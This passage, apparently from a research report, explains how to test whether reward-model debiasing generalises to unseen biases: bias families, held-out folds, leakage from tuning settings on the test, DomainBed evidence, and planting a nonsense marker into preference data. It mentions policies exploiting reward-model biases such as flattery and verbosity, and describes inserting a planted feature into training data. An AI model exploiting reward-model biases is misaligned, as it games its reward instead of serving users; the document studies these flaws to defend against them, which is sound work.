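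Training on paraphrases is a real case of this ambiguity. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model with an added penalty on the squared difference between its scores for an answer and for a paraphrase of it. The average accuracy drop under the other transformations shrank from 15.9 points to 8.3 on ordinary chat prompts, and from 21.9 to 16.6 on code and mathematics, which the training data did not explicitly include. The drop on chat prompts shrank partly because accuracy on the original pairs fell from 93.6% to 90.5%, but accuracy on the transformed pairs also rose from 78.3% to 82.6%.

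Wu and colleagues present the gain as generalisation to distinct transformations. It could also mean that most of the 28 transformations exploit one weakness, oversensitivity to surface wording. In that case they would be a single family, and the gain would show little about protection against invented detail or agreement with the user.

### Grouping by closeness inside the model

A tester can find each trait's direction in the reward model's activations, as Fein and colleagues do, and check whether two directions point the same way. This is the reward-model counterpart of the distance that Mintun and colleagues used. It is quick once there are examples of each trait, and it doesn't require debiasing anything.

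Closeness alone does not determine transfer, though. Suppose the score is w · h, where h is the vector of final activations and w the weights of the last layer. Let p be the direction for trait A, scaled to length one, and d the shift in activations that trait B causes. Removing p changes the strength of B from

w · d to w · d − (p · d)(w · p)

The edit subtracts (w · p)(p · d) from the bias for trait B, so B does not change if p · d is zero. If p · d = 0.6 and w · p = 1, a bias of 0.9 shrinks to 0.3, but a bias of 0.2 becomes −0.4, which is twice as large and in the opposite direction. This happens even though the two traits are equally close in both cases. Two biases can also respond to the same kind of fix and still belong to separate families. Fein and colleagues divide biases by whether a linear edit removes them, which groups length with answer position but doesn't imply that fixing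 one fixes the other.

The approaches can again give very different answers for length and agreement. Lamparth and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Beigi and colleagues, who found that answers exploiting a reward model through flattery and through verbosity occupied nearly the same region of its activations. A detector trained on one also recognised the other, and a policy optimised to exploit one also did more of the other. This evidence suggests that the two belong in the same family, and that longer answers go with more agreement. In the Reddit data, however, the endorsing answers were shorter.

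### Choosing what to leave out of training

When the approaches disagree about whether two biases belong to the same family, holding out both is safer for testing a claim about unknown biases. Wrongly treating them as separate makes the debiasing method look more protective than it is. The opposite mistake only gives the method fewer examples.

Applied strictly to fixed groups, that rule could merge the whole list into one family. Length would be grouped with layout, agreement with length, and a particular model's style with all of them, since that style consists partly of the model's usual length, formatting and confidence. It works better to choose which biases to exclude from training separately for each test, following the lesson from image corruptions that the most similar type in training matters most. A test on agreement would drop length and layout from training but could keep odd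 typography. A test on odd typography could keep agreement and length. A test on model style would have to drop length, layout and expressed confidence, or match all three closely between the versions it compares.

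## How does a leave-one-bias-out test work?

A leave-one-bias-out test uses known biases to imitate an unknown one. A developer sorts the known biases into families, builds the debiasing method using all but one family, and checks whether the held-out bias also shrinks. They then repeat this for each of the other families. Shrestha and colleagues' rotation on Biased MNIST instead identified one variable to the method and hid six.

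For K families, the procedure is:

1. Before building anything, fix the families, the counterfactual pairs that will measure each one, and the settings to try.
2. Train the reward model without debiasing and measure the normalised strength of every family.
3. Pick a family k and remove everything about it from the method, along with any close relatives.
4. Build the method with the other K − 1 families, or fewer if relatives went too, and choose its settings using only those.
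5. Measure the strength of family k in the debiased reward model, and check that the model still ranks good answers above bad ones.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every family.
7. Report all K results, their mean and the worst.

Each pass through steps 3 to 5 is called a fold. The worst fold matters because a good average can hide a family of biases that the method left unchanged or made worse, and a policy can exploit those biases.

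### What the tester withholds

A tester who withholds length might think of deleting the training pairs in which the longer answer won. But the reward model would then have little reason to favour length in the first place. Its length bias would come out small with or without debiasing, and the method would get credit for resisting something that was never there. The correlation between length and winning has to stay in the preference data. What the tester removes is everything the developer told the method about length, which can be in several places:

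- **Counterfactual pairs.** Any pairs that show the method what a length difference looks like have to go.
- **Penalty terms.** *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), for example, adds a term to the training loss that discourages the reward model from favouring bold type and lists. *From Lists to Emojis* describes a trade-off between this format bias and the model's quality, which depends on the weight of the term.
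- **Augmentation prompts.** If a prompt asks a language model to improve an answer "without making it longer", the last phrase has to go.
- **Validation data.** Examples that expose the bias can shape the method through the choice of settings. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* uses 500 benchmark examples to decide how many neurons to change for each of its five biases. With seven options per bias, there are 16,807 combinations, and the search tries 100 of them. To withhold bold type, a tester would have to drop its neurons and run the search again over the other four biases.
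- **Filters.** Deleting preference pairs is also a way of telling the method about a bias. *From Lists to Emojis* tried this too, removing 57% of the pairs to get rid of format bias, and the resulting reward model scored worse on RewardBench.

Filters that leak information about the held-out bias are easy to miss when they look like ordinary data cleaning. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that covers 12 types of bias. For every type except length, it includes only pairs in which the worse answer is at most twice as long as the better one. This is good practice in a test set because it keeps length from distorting the other measurements. The same filter on the training data would leak information about length into a fold that is supposed to withhold it.

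The tester can't control everything that the language model writing the training examples has already learned. The model was probably trained on text about length bias, and may avoid that bias without being told to.

### Methods that take no list

A leave-one-bias-out test shows almost nothing about a method that takes no list of biases. CROME, for example, makes its ties by putting two answers under an unrelated prompt. In an example from Srivastava and colleagues, a reward model has learned to reward bullet points, and the ties teach it to give them no credit when the content has nothing to do with the question. Neither the ties nor CROME's rewrites target a named bias family, so there is nothing to remove, and every fold produces the same reward model.

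Only the choice of settings can differ. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the training loss has a coefficient, λ, that weighs debiasing against fitting the preferences. The scores stay strongly correlated with a bias attribute if λ is too small, and accuracy on RewardBench drops sharply if it is too large. As with LFF's setting, a developer who picks λ by watching the correlation with length has tuned the method against length.

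If a debiasing method doesn't use a list of biases, the tester can build it once, choosing its settings without looking at any of the K bias families, and then test it on all K. Whether this counts as a held-out test depends on what the developer looked at while designing the method, which an outsider usually can't check.

### Three versions to compare

The strength of a withheld bias means little by itself. A tester needs three versions of the reward model, usually called arms:

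- **No debiasing** gives the baseline strength, b₀.
- **Told all K** gives the strength when family k is named, b_named.
- **Told K − 1** gives the strength when family k is withheld, b_withheld.

The reduction in each debiased arm is the same ratio as in the transfer matrix, 1 − |b| / |b₀|, and the gap is the difference between the two reductions:

gap = reduction when named − reduction when withheld

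Suppose a reward model's bias toward agreeing with the user has a baseline strength of 1.0. Debiasing lowers it to 0.2 when the developer includes examples of agreement and to 0.85 when they withhold them. The reductions are 80% and 15%, a gap of 65 percentage points. The method works well on agreement when it has those examples, but less than a fifth of that benefit carries over from the other families.

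A small gap can also mean that the method barely works. If naming agreement had only cut the strength to 0.9, the reductions would be 10% and 15%, and the gap would be slightly negative. Testers should therefore publish both reductions and the signed strengths as well as the gap. The signs matter because going from 1.0 to −0.85 counts as a 15% reduction under this formula even though the bias has reversed. If a family's baseline is close to zero, a tiny change can produce a huge percentage, so the raw change is more informative.

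The arms should differ only in the information the developer gave the method about the biases. Comparing the method with an untrained model is an easy mistake. Zhou and colleagues measure bias by the share of correct verdicts that become wrong after they add a misleading trait. For a language model that writes out its verdicts, this share was 26.9% before any training, 20.7% after training without examples of the biases, and 10.8% after the same training with those examples. Debiasing seems to remove 60% of these errors when compared with the untrained model, but it removes 48% when compared with the model trained without the examples, which is the proper baseline.

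The amount of data can also differ between arms. With eight families and the same number of examples per family, the arm trained on all eight has one-seventh more debiasing data than the arm trained on seven. The tester can give the seven-family arm extra examples from its own families, so that the gap between the arms' results isn't partly due to the amount of data.

### Checking that quality survives

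A reward model can lose a bias by becoming worse at its job, or by swinging to the opposite bias. Overall accuracy can miss the second problem. RM-Bench is a benchmark with an easy split, where the better answer is also the more stylish one, and a hard split, where the worse answer is more stylish. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* reports what happened when an existing method estimated how much of each score depended on length and subtracted that part. The reward model was FsfairX:

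| | Easy split | Hard split | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| After | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

Overall accuracy didn't change, but the model went from favouring stylish answers to marking them down. For each family, the tester should therefore measure accuracy separately on pairs where the better answer has more of the trait and pairs where it has less. If debiasing works, accuracy should rise on the second set without falling much on the first.

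The training data can cause this kind of reversal. Zhou and colleagues added the biased traits only to the worse answers. A reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B and trained on this data was right on 75.5% of the original pairs and 80.5% of the altered pairs, where traits such as length and confidence had been moved to the worse answer. Without that data, and with an older loss function, the figures were 77.0% and 56.9%. The model may have scored higher on the altered pairs because it now treats these traits as signs of a bad answer, or because the rewriting made the bad answers easier to spot. JudgeBiasBench can't be used to tell which, because it has no pairs in which a longer or more confident answer is the better one. Accuracy on four general benchmarks changed by less than three points, so any reversal did limited damage there.

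Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, train a model to ignore hints such as "90% of people choose X". The hint points to the right answer in half of the examples and to a wrong one in the other half, so the model gains nothing by following or opposing it.

Fein and colleagues check general accuracy with a non-inferiority test, which looks for evidence that accuracy has fallen by less than a chosen margin. All their debiasing edits passed with a margin of five percentage points. An edit could pass at that margin despite a real loss of three or four points, so a tester who expects modest gains on withheld biases would need a tighter one.

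### Choosing settings inside each fold

Most methods have settings, such as the weight of a penalty. If developers try 20 values of a setting in each fold and keep the one that shrinks the withheld bias most, they have used that bias to build the method.

Researchers who train image classifiers to work on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, or domains, have faced the same problem. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that choosing settings is itself a learning problem, and that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing them. It compares three rules, which translate to reward models as follows.

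The rule that needs the least compute is to set aside some examples of each named family and pick the setting that does best on them. With 8 families and 20 settings, the whole test then takes 8 × 20 = 160 trainings. This rule uses no information about the withheld family, but it favours settings that suit the named biases, which may not carry over to a new bias.

Nested selection instead repeats the leave-one-out idea inside each fold. Say length is the withheld family. For each of the 20 settings, the developer leaves out one of the other seven families, builds the method with the remaining six, and measures the family they left out. They do this for all seven and average the results. The setting with the best average wins, and the developer refits the method with it on all seven families before measuring length. The total is

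8 × 7 × 20 = 1,120 inner trainings, plus 8 refits.

Half of the inner trainings are duplicates. A model trained without length and layout can be used in both of their folds. Its score on layout helps choose the setting for the length fold, and its score on length helps choose the setting for the layout fold. Reusing these models cuts the inner trainings to 560 without leakage, because no family's score influences the choice of setting in its own fold.

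One way to choose a method's settings is to compare them on the withheld family itself, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call oracle selection. They don't consider this a valid benchmark, and they ask researchers who use it to label the results and limit how often they look at the test domain.

Whether nesting is practical depends on the method. Fein and colleagues' edit involves no training, so testing 1,000 variants is feasible. Retraining a reward model with billions of parameters 560 times takes far more compute, so a developer might try five settings instead of 20 or choose them on a smaller model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 image networks, partly because they repeated the entire study three times with new random choices. Repeating it shows how much of a result is due to luck in the search for settings.

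### What the folds have in common

The K results are not independent. With eight families, any two folds share six of their seven training families, as well as the preference data and usually the starting model. If the examples for length are poor, they affect training in seven of the eight folds. A confidence interval that treats the folds as independent will therefore usually be too narrow. Eight families also provide limited evidence about unknown ones.

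Leaving things out one at a time can also distort results in a less obvious way. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, study the ordinary version of the technique, which withholds single examples. Take N examples with labels of 0 or 1 and an average label of μ. Withholding an example with label y changes the average of the rest to

(μN − y) / (N − 1)

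The average training label is slightly lower when the withheld label is 1 and slightly higher when it is 0, so it reveals the withheld label. Austin and colleagues built a dummy model that ignores the data and outputs minus the average training label, and it got a perfect score on random labels. Real models tend to do the opposite and predict something close to the average, so the test makes them look worse than they are. On random data, where a fair test gives a ranking score of 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23.

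Leaving out one bias family at a time can make a method look systematically wrong because of the arithmetic alone. Imagine four families with strengths of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.0, and a crude method that corrects each held-out family by the average strength of the other three. It corrects the 0.9 family by 0.3 and the 0.0 family by 0.6, so the strongest bias gets the smallest correction and the harmless trait gets the largest. Across the four families, the correlation between the corrections and the true strengths is −1.

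The distortion in Austin and colleagues' study comes from pooling predictions across folds. The reductions defined above avoid it because the tester calculates each one within its own fold before averaging them. The same applies to the inner folds used to choose settings. Austin and colleagues found that nesting alone didn't remove the distortion. In one of their medical datasets, pooling led to the choice of much weaker regularisation, the restraint that keeps a model from fitting noise. A developer who pooled scores across inner folds could likewise choose poor debiasing settings.

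Their remedy is to also drop one training example with the opposite label in each fold, so that the mix of labels never changes. For biases, the equivalent of a label is whether the reward model rewards or penalises the trait. With six rewarded traits and two penalised ones, each fold would train on five and one. This removes a second family from training when there are only eight, so it may be better to train on all seven remaining families and publish the direction of each bias.

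### The nearest published tests

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run the full rotation with all three arms on a reward model or an AI judge (a language model prompted to compare answers), though a few come close.

Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, trained a detector that reads a judge's verdict, flags possible bias and writes an explanation, after which the judge can reconsider. They trained it on four biases: length, answer position, majority opinion and emotional tone. They report that it generalises strongly across biases. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested the eight-billion-parameter version on three other biases, with 500 questions for each. The wrong answers had invented citations, a confident tone or professional formatting. These are the changes in the judges' accuracy,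 in percentage points:

| Bias (none used in training) | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | +2.4 | +6.4 | +10.8 |
| Confident tone | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Formatting | −2.6 | −1.2 | −2.6 |

Accuracy rose by an average of 1.2 points, but it fell in five of the nine cases, and formatting got worse for every judge. Many of the differences are small enough to be noise. Yin and colleagues used one fixed split and did not train a detector on the three new biases, which they expect would have done better. Without that detector, we can't calculate the gap between the two. The detector they did train also made all three judges less consistent when the order of the answers changed, even though position was one of its training biases.

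A second experiment by Yin and colleagues comes closer to measuring a gap. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to review its own verdicts for bias, and varied how much they told it about which bias to look for. The table shows their results converted to errors per 500 questions. For position bias, an error is a verdict that changed with the order of the answers.

| Bias | No review | Told the exact bias | Told all seven | Told none |
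|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 30 | 7 | 11 | 26 |
| Position | 63 | 37 | 49 | 34 |
| Majority opinion | 23 | 13 | 28 | 23 |
| Emotional tone | 68 | 51 | 51 | 49 |
| Invented citations | 106 | 78 | 78 | 96 |
| Confident tone | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Formatting | 12 | 8 | 13 | 13 |

For position and emotional tone, a general review was nearly as effective as one that named the bias. For length, naming the exact bias removed 77% of the errors and a general review removed 13%. For invented citations, they removed 26% and 9%. Yin and colleagues still conclude that a general review is nearly as effective. Their study has no arm that names only the other six biases, and a model like Claude has very likely read about most of these biases already, so telling it none of them is a weak way to withhold them.

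Wang and colleagues trained on a single bias, the majority-opinion hint, and tested on three others. Their models choose between two answers but are not reward models. They report large gains on the unseen biases, but part of the gain comes from the models getting better at the questions, as the validation results for their four-billion-parameter model show. Its accuracy without any hint rose from 66.2% to 80.8%. With a false claim of expert support for the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 74.0%, so the false claim lowered accuracy by 5.7 points before training and 6.8 after. Irrelevant distractions lowered accuracy by 20.3 points before training and 6.9 after, which looks like transfer. The majority hint, the bias they trained on, lowered it by 2.9 points before training and 12.1 after. The validation results cover only 246 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

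*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* comes closest to a rotation on a reward model. It drops its neuron-editing correction for each of five biases in turn and keeps the other four. It then trains a policy on the reward model's choices and reports the policy's benchmark scores and answer length, but not the strength of the dropped bias in the reward model. Dropping either the length correction or the bold-type correction made the policy's answers about 1% longer.

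## How can tuning on the test biases inflate the results?

A developer can keep a bias out of the training data and still fit the method to it by checking results on that bias while choosing settings. They can then truthfully report that the training data contained no examples of it.

Tuning on the test biases is selection leakage. It increases the measured bias reduction on the withheld family, which narrows the gap between the named and withheld arms and makes the method look more general than it is.

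### How a withheld bias reaches the method

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, list ordinary ways in which analysts wear out held-out data. They tune settings on it, select features with it, use it to decide when to stop, and make decisions by hand after seeing a result. Debiasing work has all of these channels and a few of its own:

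| Channel | How the withheld bias gets in |
|---|---|
| Penalty weight | The developer keeps the weight that shrinks the withheld bias most |
| Early stopping | They save the checkpoint at which the withheld bias is lowest |
| Augmentation variants | They generate several sets of counterfactual pairs and keep the set that transfers best |
| Prompt wording | They see a poor result, then reword the prompt that produces the training pairs |
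| Choice of benchmark | They test on several benchmarks and report the favourable ones |
| Researchers' knowledge | They design the method with well-known biases in mind |
| The writing model's knowledge | The language model that writes the pairs has read about the bias |

The choice of benchmark can make an ineffective method appear to work. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates this with a cartoon in which scientists test one colour of jelly bean after another until one appears to cause acne. Suppose a debiasing method does nothing, and each test has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. If the developer tests 14 independent biases, the chance that at least one appears to improve is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%.

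Researchers' prior knowledge can also inflate the results, though more slowly. Anyone designing a debiasing method in 2026 knows that reward models have favoured long answers, and may start from a published method that became popular because it worked on length. Holding out length when developing the new method doesn't undo that earlier selection, and nobody can count how many alternatives the field discarded.

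The language model that writes the pairs may avoid a well-known bias, such as length, without being told to. A tester can partly check for this by measuring the withheld trait in the generated pairs. If the two versions in each pair differ much less in length than ordinary preference pairs do, the model may have controlled for length because it is a well-known bias. The lengths could also be similar because the model made only small edits, and this check can't distinguish between the two explanations.

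### What luck alone adds

Trying many settings inflates the best result even when all the settings are equally good. Measurements are noisy, and the highest one usually owes part of its position to luck. If N settings have the same true merit and each measurement has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, then

expected overstatement = σ × m(N)

where m(N) is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 settings, m is about 1.87. With noise of two percentage points, the winner looks about 3.7 points better than it is.

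Noise of that size is realistic. An accuracy of 70% measured on 500 pairs has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about two points. The overstatement grows slowly with the number of settings:

| Settings tried | m(N) | Overstatement with two points of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5 |

Cheap methods, such as Fein and colleagues' edits to a reward model's activations, are therefore more exposed.

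The calculation assumes independent noise, but real settings often share some of their noise. If two penalty weights produce nearly the same verdicts on the same 500 pairs, their scores tend to be too high or too low together. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors of any two settings, the overstatement for 20 settings halves to about 1.9 points. The overstatement also shrinks when the settings differ in their true scores, because part of the winner's lead is then real. If the true scores have a standard deviation of two points, the same as the noise, the overstatement is about 2.6 points.

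Averaging over folds may not remove the inflation. If a developer uses each fold's withheld family to pick the best of 20 settings for that fold, each of the eight results is 3.7 points too high, and so is their average. If the developer instead picks one setting for all eight folds by its average result, the noise in that average is 2/√8, or 0.7 points, and the overstatement falls to 1.3 points.

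The baseline needs the same number of attempts as the debiasing method. Comparing the best of 20 debiased models with a single ordinary one gives the debiasing method an advantage of 3.7 points. Giving both arms 20 attempts removes most of that advantage.

Larger test sets reduce the effect of luck, but they don't prevent another kind of inflation. A setting can really work better on the withheld bias without working any better on other unseen biases. If the developer chose the setting because it worked well on the withheld bias, the result will hold up on more pairs about the same trait but still overstate protection against other unseen biases.

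### DomainBed and the coloured digits

The clearest measurement of this effect comes from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's study of image classifiers. Published results had come from different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings, and some papers did not explain how they chose settings. The study's software, DomainBed, ran every method under the same conditions, with 20 random settings for each method and test domain.

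*Fishr* (2021) describes Colored MNIST, a dataset in which colour is a planted shortcut. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Each digit also has one of two colours, which agrees with the label 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third. A network that has learned to predict the label from colour will therefore be wrong on 90% of the images in the third domain. DomainBed holds out each domain in turn and trains on the other two.

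One of the methods, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), aims to learn features for which the same final classifier is best in every training domain. Colour should fail that requirement because it is more reliable in one domain than in another. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared IRM with plain training, which minimises the average error on all the training images together, under each of their three selection rules. Training-domain selection validates on images set aside from the training domains and assumes that the test domain resembles them. Leave-one-domain-out selection, the counterpart of nested selection over bias families, assumes that the training and test domains are drawn from a common pool. Test-domain selection, the oracle, validates on images from the test domain.

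These are the average accuracies on Colored MNIST, in percent, in the first version of the study from July 2020 and in the version published in 2021:

| Rule | Plain training, 2020 | IRM, 2020 | Plain training, 2021 | IRM, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| Leave one domain out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 36.7 | 40.3 |
| Test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 | 57.8 | 67.7 |

In the first version of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's paper, IRM beat plain training by 11.7 points when they chose settings on the test domain but trailed it by 0.2 when they chose on the training domains. In the published version, IRM led by 9.9 points with test-domain selection and by 0.5 with training-domain selection. Both methods picked from the same 20 trained networks, so the difference came only from how they chose the settings.

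IRM's lead under oracle selection came almost entirely from the domain with reversed colours, where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got 58.5% from IRM and 28.7% from plain training. On each of the other two domains, the methods were within half a point of each other. With training-domain selection, both methods got about 10% on the reversed domain, the score of a network that always follows colour.

The training-domain rule was very unlikely to choose a setting that made the network ignore colour. In the two domains it used for selection, following colour gives 85% accuracy on average, while ignoring it gives at most 75%, so such a setting would score at least ten points lower and be rejected. The oracle selected on the test domain, where colour was misleading, so it kept the settings that made the network rely on colour less.

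The oracle chose settings on one set of test-domain images, and the tables report accuracy on another, so luck in measurement explains little of the inflation. The chosen settings did suit reversed colours, but nobody could have known to pick them without seeing reversed colours.

The same problem can arise in reward models. If longer answers win most of the validation pairs, a penalty strong enough to remove the length bias may lower accuracy on those pairs, so a developer who tunes for accuracy alone will choose too weak a penalty. Tuning on the held-out bias will lead to a better value, but the developer will then credit the method with an improvement that came from tuning on the test.

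IRM may have been at a disadvantage in DomainBed. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that the original IRM experiment used 25,000 images per training step, while DomainBed used fewer than 512, and that smaller batches make it much harder to learn what stays the same across domains. *Fishr* adds that the original settings came from a search of 50 trials, compared with 20 in DomainBed. These differences make DomainBed weaker evidence against IRM, but they don't explain why the same networks gave different results under different selection rules.

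### An honest rule can choose badly

Leave-one-domain-out selection did worse than the simpler training-domain rule. In the first version of the study, plain training averaged 63.8% accuracy over all seven datasets with leave-one-domain-out selection and 67.0% with training-domain selection. The published figures are 63.2% and 66.6%.

Colored MNIST accounts for about three-fifths of the published difference. Leave-one-domain-out trailed training-domain selection by 1.5 points over the other six datasets and by 14.8 on Colored MNIST, probably because that dataset has so few domains. Suppose the test domain is the one where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time. Leave-one-domain-out then trains on the 80% domain and validates on the reversed one, and vice versa. A network that follows colour gets 10% and 20% accuracy, while a network that has learned nothing gets 50%, so the rule favours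 settings under which the network barely learns. Plain training scored 50.0% on that test domain with this rule and 71.7% with training-domain selection.

With eight bias families, each inner loop has seven to work with, so a collapse of this kind is less likely in a debiasing test. It could still happen if the reward model rewards some traits and penalises others, because a method tuned to lower the reward for one trait might worsen the bias on another. A developer should check whether nested selection has picked the weakest debiasing setting in every fold.

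Which of the two selection rules does better also varies. For one training strategy in *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025), leave-one-domain-out selection averaged 44.1% accuracy on Colored MNIST, compared with 33.8% for training-domain selection and 44.7% for the oracle. All three are worse than guessing, so this is weak evidence that leave-one-domain-out selection works well.

The oracle also raised plain training's average over the seven datasets from 66.6% to 68.7%, even though plain training has no mechanism for resisting shortcuts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that none of the other thirteen methods beat plain training by more than one point under any selection rule. This holds in their published table for two of the rules. Under leave-one-domain-out, though, CORAL averaged 65.0% and plain training 63.2%. CORAL aligns the statistics of a network's features across domains. They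 report that no improvement over plain training was statistically significant.

No published study appears to have run the three-rule comparison on reward models, so nobody knows how large the effect is there. But it could occur, because developers often use RewardBench accuracy to judge whether a debiasing method has damaged a reward model. Wu and colleagues found that the better answer in RewardBench's mathematics pairs always had its result in a box. A developer who picks checkpoints by their RewardBench score would therefore favour models that had learned to reward boxes, even without training on the benchmark.

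### Keeping the test bias out

Nested selection keeps the withheld family out of the choice of settings, but only for one round. If the developer sees a poor result on a withheld family such as agreement, redesigns the method and runs the whole procedure again, information from the test leaks into the new design, even if every fold follows the rules.

One way to limit this inflation is to reserve one bias family for tuning. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) used a similar rule for medical data, choosing settings on one set of hospital records and running the final test on another. Some of its experiments added a misleading feature and made the validation data an intermediate case between training and test. With bias families, a developer could tune on the bias toward invented detail, for example, and save the bias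 toward agreement for the final test. This uses up one of the few families available, and the chosen settings will carry over only if the tuning family resembles the unseen ones in relevant ways.

Capping the number of test queries limits how much a developer can learn. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz let the oracle method use only one test result per setting, taken after training had finished, which ruled out early stopping on the test domain. With 20 settings, IRM still led by about ten points. A cap is better at limiting false successes due to luck. Dwork and colleagues show that if the information a developer receives can take at most K different values, the chance of a false success rises by at most a factor of K. For example, if a developer learns only which of 20 settings won, a claim that would otherwise pass by luck 1% of the time has at most a 20% chance of doing so. If the developer learns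 all 20 scores to one decimal place, K is so large that the bound is useless.

**The reusable holdout** answers many questions while revealing little about the held-out data. In Dwork and colleagues' version, called Thresholdout, the analyst has full access to the training set but can query the holdout only through an algorithm:

1. The analyst submits a quantity to measure, such as a model's accuracy.
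2. The algorithm computes it on the training set and on the holdout.
3. If the two are within a threshold of each other, such as 0.01 plus a little random noise, it returns the training figure.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout figure with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

An analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout from results that hold up on it, so they can make a very large number of queries as long as few reveal overfitting. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggested using such tools to control access to the test domain but did not use them in their experiments.

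Thresholdout is poorly suited to testing on unseen biases. Its accuracy guarantee assumes that the holdout examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and it covers only new examples from that distribution. Applied to agreement pairs, it would guard against overfitting to those pairs but not to agreement itself. A withheld family is also meant to differ from the training families. If a method cuts the named biases by 80% and the withheld one by 15%, the two figures will be far apart on almost every query, and each of those queries will use up some of Thresholdout's budget.

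The proven guarantee also requires about 4.5 million holdout examples for 20 queries, a budget of one, a tolerance of five points and 95% confidence. The proof is probably loose, and the algorithm may work with far fewer. But if the developer fixes all 20 settings before seeing any results, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives the same tolerance and confidence with about 1,300 examples.

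Before the test, the developer can publish the settings, the prompts, the benchmarks and the rule for choosing a winner, much as Mintun and colleagues did with their new image corruptions. An outsider can then count the attempts and correct for luck, but can't tell what the developer tried before publishing the plan.

**A third party holding the test families** could close that loophole. The developer would hand over the debiasing method, and the third party would build the arms, measure the withheld biases and release one set of results. The third party would need the code and enough computing power to train the reward models. It would also have to limit repeat submissions, because a developer who resubmitted after each score would be tuning on the test again. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) mentions an algorithm by Blum and Hardt that keeps competition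 leaderboards accurate under repeated submissions. Like Thresholdout, it protects the accuracy of scores on one holdout set, so it wouldn't stop developers from learning which biases the test contains.

They could probably guess most of them anyway, because length, layout, agreement and position are all in the published literature.

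## What can planted artificial features show that natural biases cannot?

A developer can't guess a bias that a tester has just made up. The tester can create one by planting a feature, which means inserting an artificial trait into the preference data so that it correlates with preferred answers. For example, the tester might add a nonsense word, "velmora", to the end of some answers, mostly ones that won. A reward model trained on those data will learn to reward "velmora".

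The tester added the word "velmora" after the judges had compared the answers, so it can't have influenced their choices, and the tester knows that it is worthless. Length is less clear-cut, because longer answers sometimes win for good reasons and the right reward for length may not be zero. The right reward for "velmora" is exactly zero, so a debiased reward model that penalises the word is as wrong as one that rewards it.

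The tester decides how strongly the planted word correlates with winning. Since no published work mentions the word, neither the researchers nor the language model that writes their training pairs can have designed around it. Adding a word gives a perfect counterfactual pair because nothing else in the answer changes. It doesn't require a rewriter, which might silently correct typos, as happened with the film reviews that Reber and colleagues used.

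### Planting a marker

The procedure for a single planted marker is:

1. Take ordinary preference pairs with their recorded winners, and set some aside for testing.
2. Pick a marker that never appears in them.
3. Add it to each preferred answer with a probability of 80% and to each rejected answer with a probability of 20%, using a separate random draw for every answer.
4. Keep the recorded winners as they are, and train the reward model in the usual way.

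Multiplying the probabilities gives four kinds of pair:

| Marker appears in | Calculation | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer only | 0.8 × 0.8 | 64% |
| Rejected answer only | 0.2 × 0.2 | 4% |
| Both | 0.8 × 0.2 | 16% |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.8 | 16% |

A reward model that used only the marker would be right on the 64%, wrong on the 4%, and would have to guess on the other 32%. Guessing is right half the time, so the model would predict 80% of preferences correctly.

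Say this model gives w points to a marked answer and none to an unmarked one. Pairs with the marker in both answers or in neither have no effect on w. Among the rest, the marked answer wins 64 times out of 68, and training adjusts w until the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that share:

σ(w) = 0.64 / 0.68, so w = ln(0.64 / 0.04) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

A real reward model also scores the rest of the answer, but in theory that doesn't lower the marker's weight. The tester adds the marker at random, with a probability that depends only on whether the answer won, so among winners, and among losers, the marker is independent of everything else in the answer. Alavi had to assume this independence to show that each feature gets a weight equal to its log-odds, whereas here the tester creates it. In a well-fitted model, a better answer without the marker that leads by 1.5 points on content would lose by 1.27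 points to a worse answer with it.

The weight depends on both the rates and how the tester places the marker. Suppose the tester marks exactly one answer in every pair, the preferred one in 80% of pairs and the rejected one in the other 20%. The marker still predicts 80% of preferences, but the odds are 4 to 1 instead of 16 to 1, so the weight is ln 4, or 1.39.

### Checking that the reward model learned it

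If an untreated reward model never learned the marker, every debiasing method will seem to protect against it. The tester should therefore first train a model without debiasing and measure the marker's bias strength. With 80% and 20% insertion, a strength near 2.77 means the model learned the marker. After a short training run, the strength might be only 0.2, which would leave little bias to remove.

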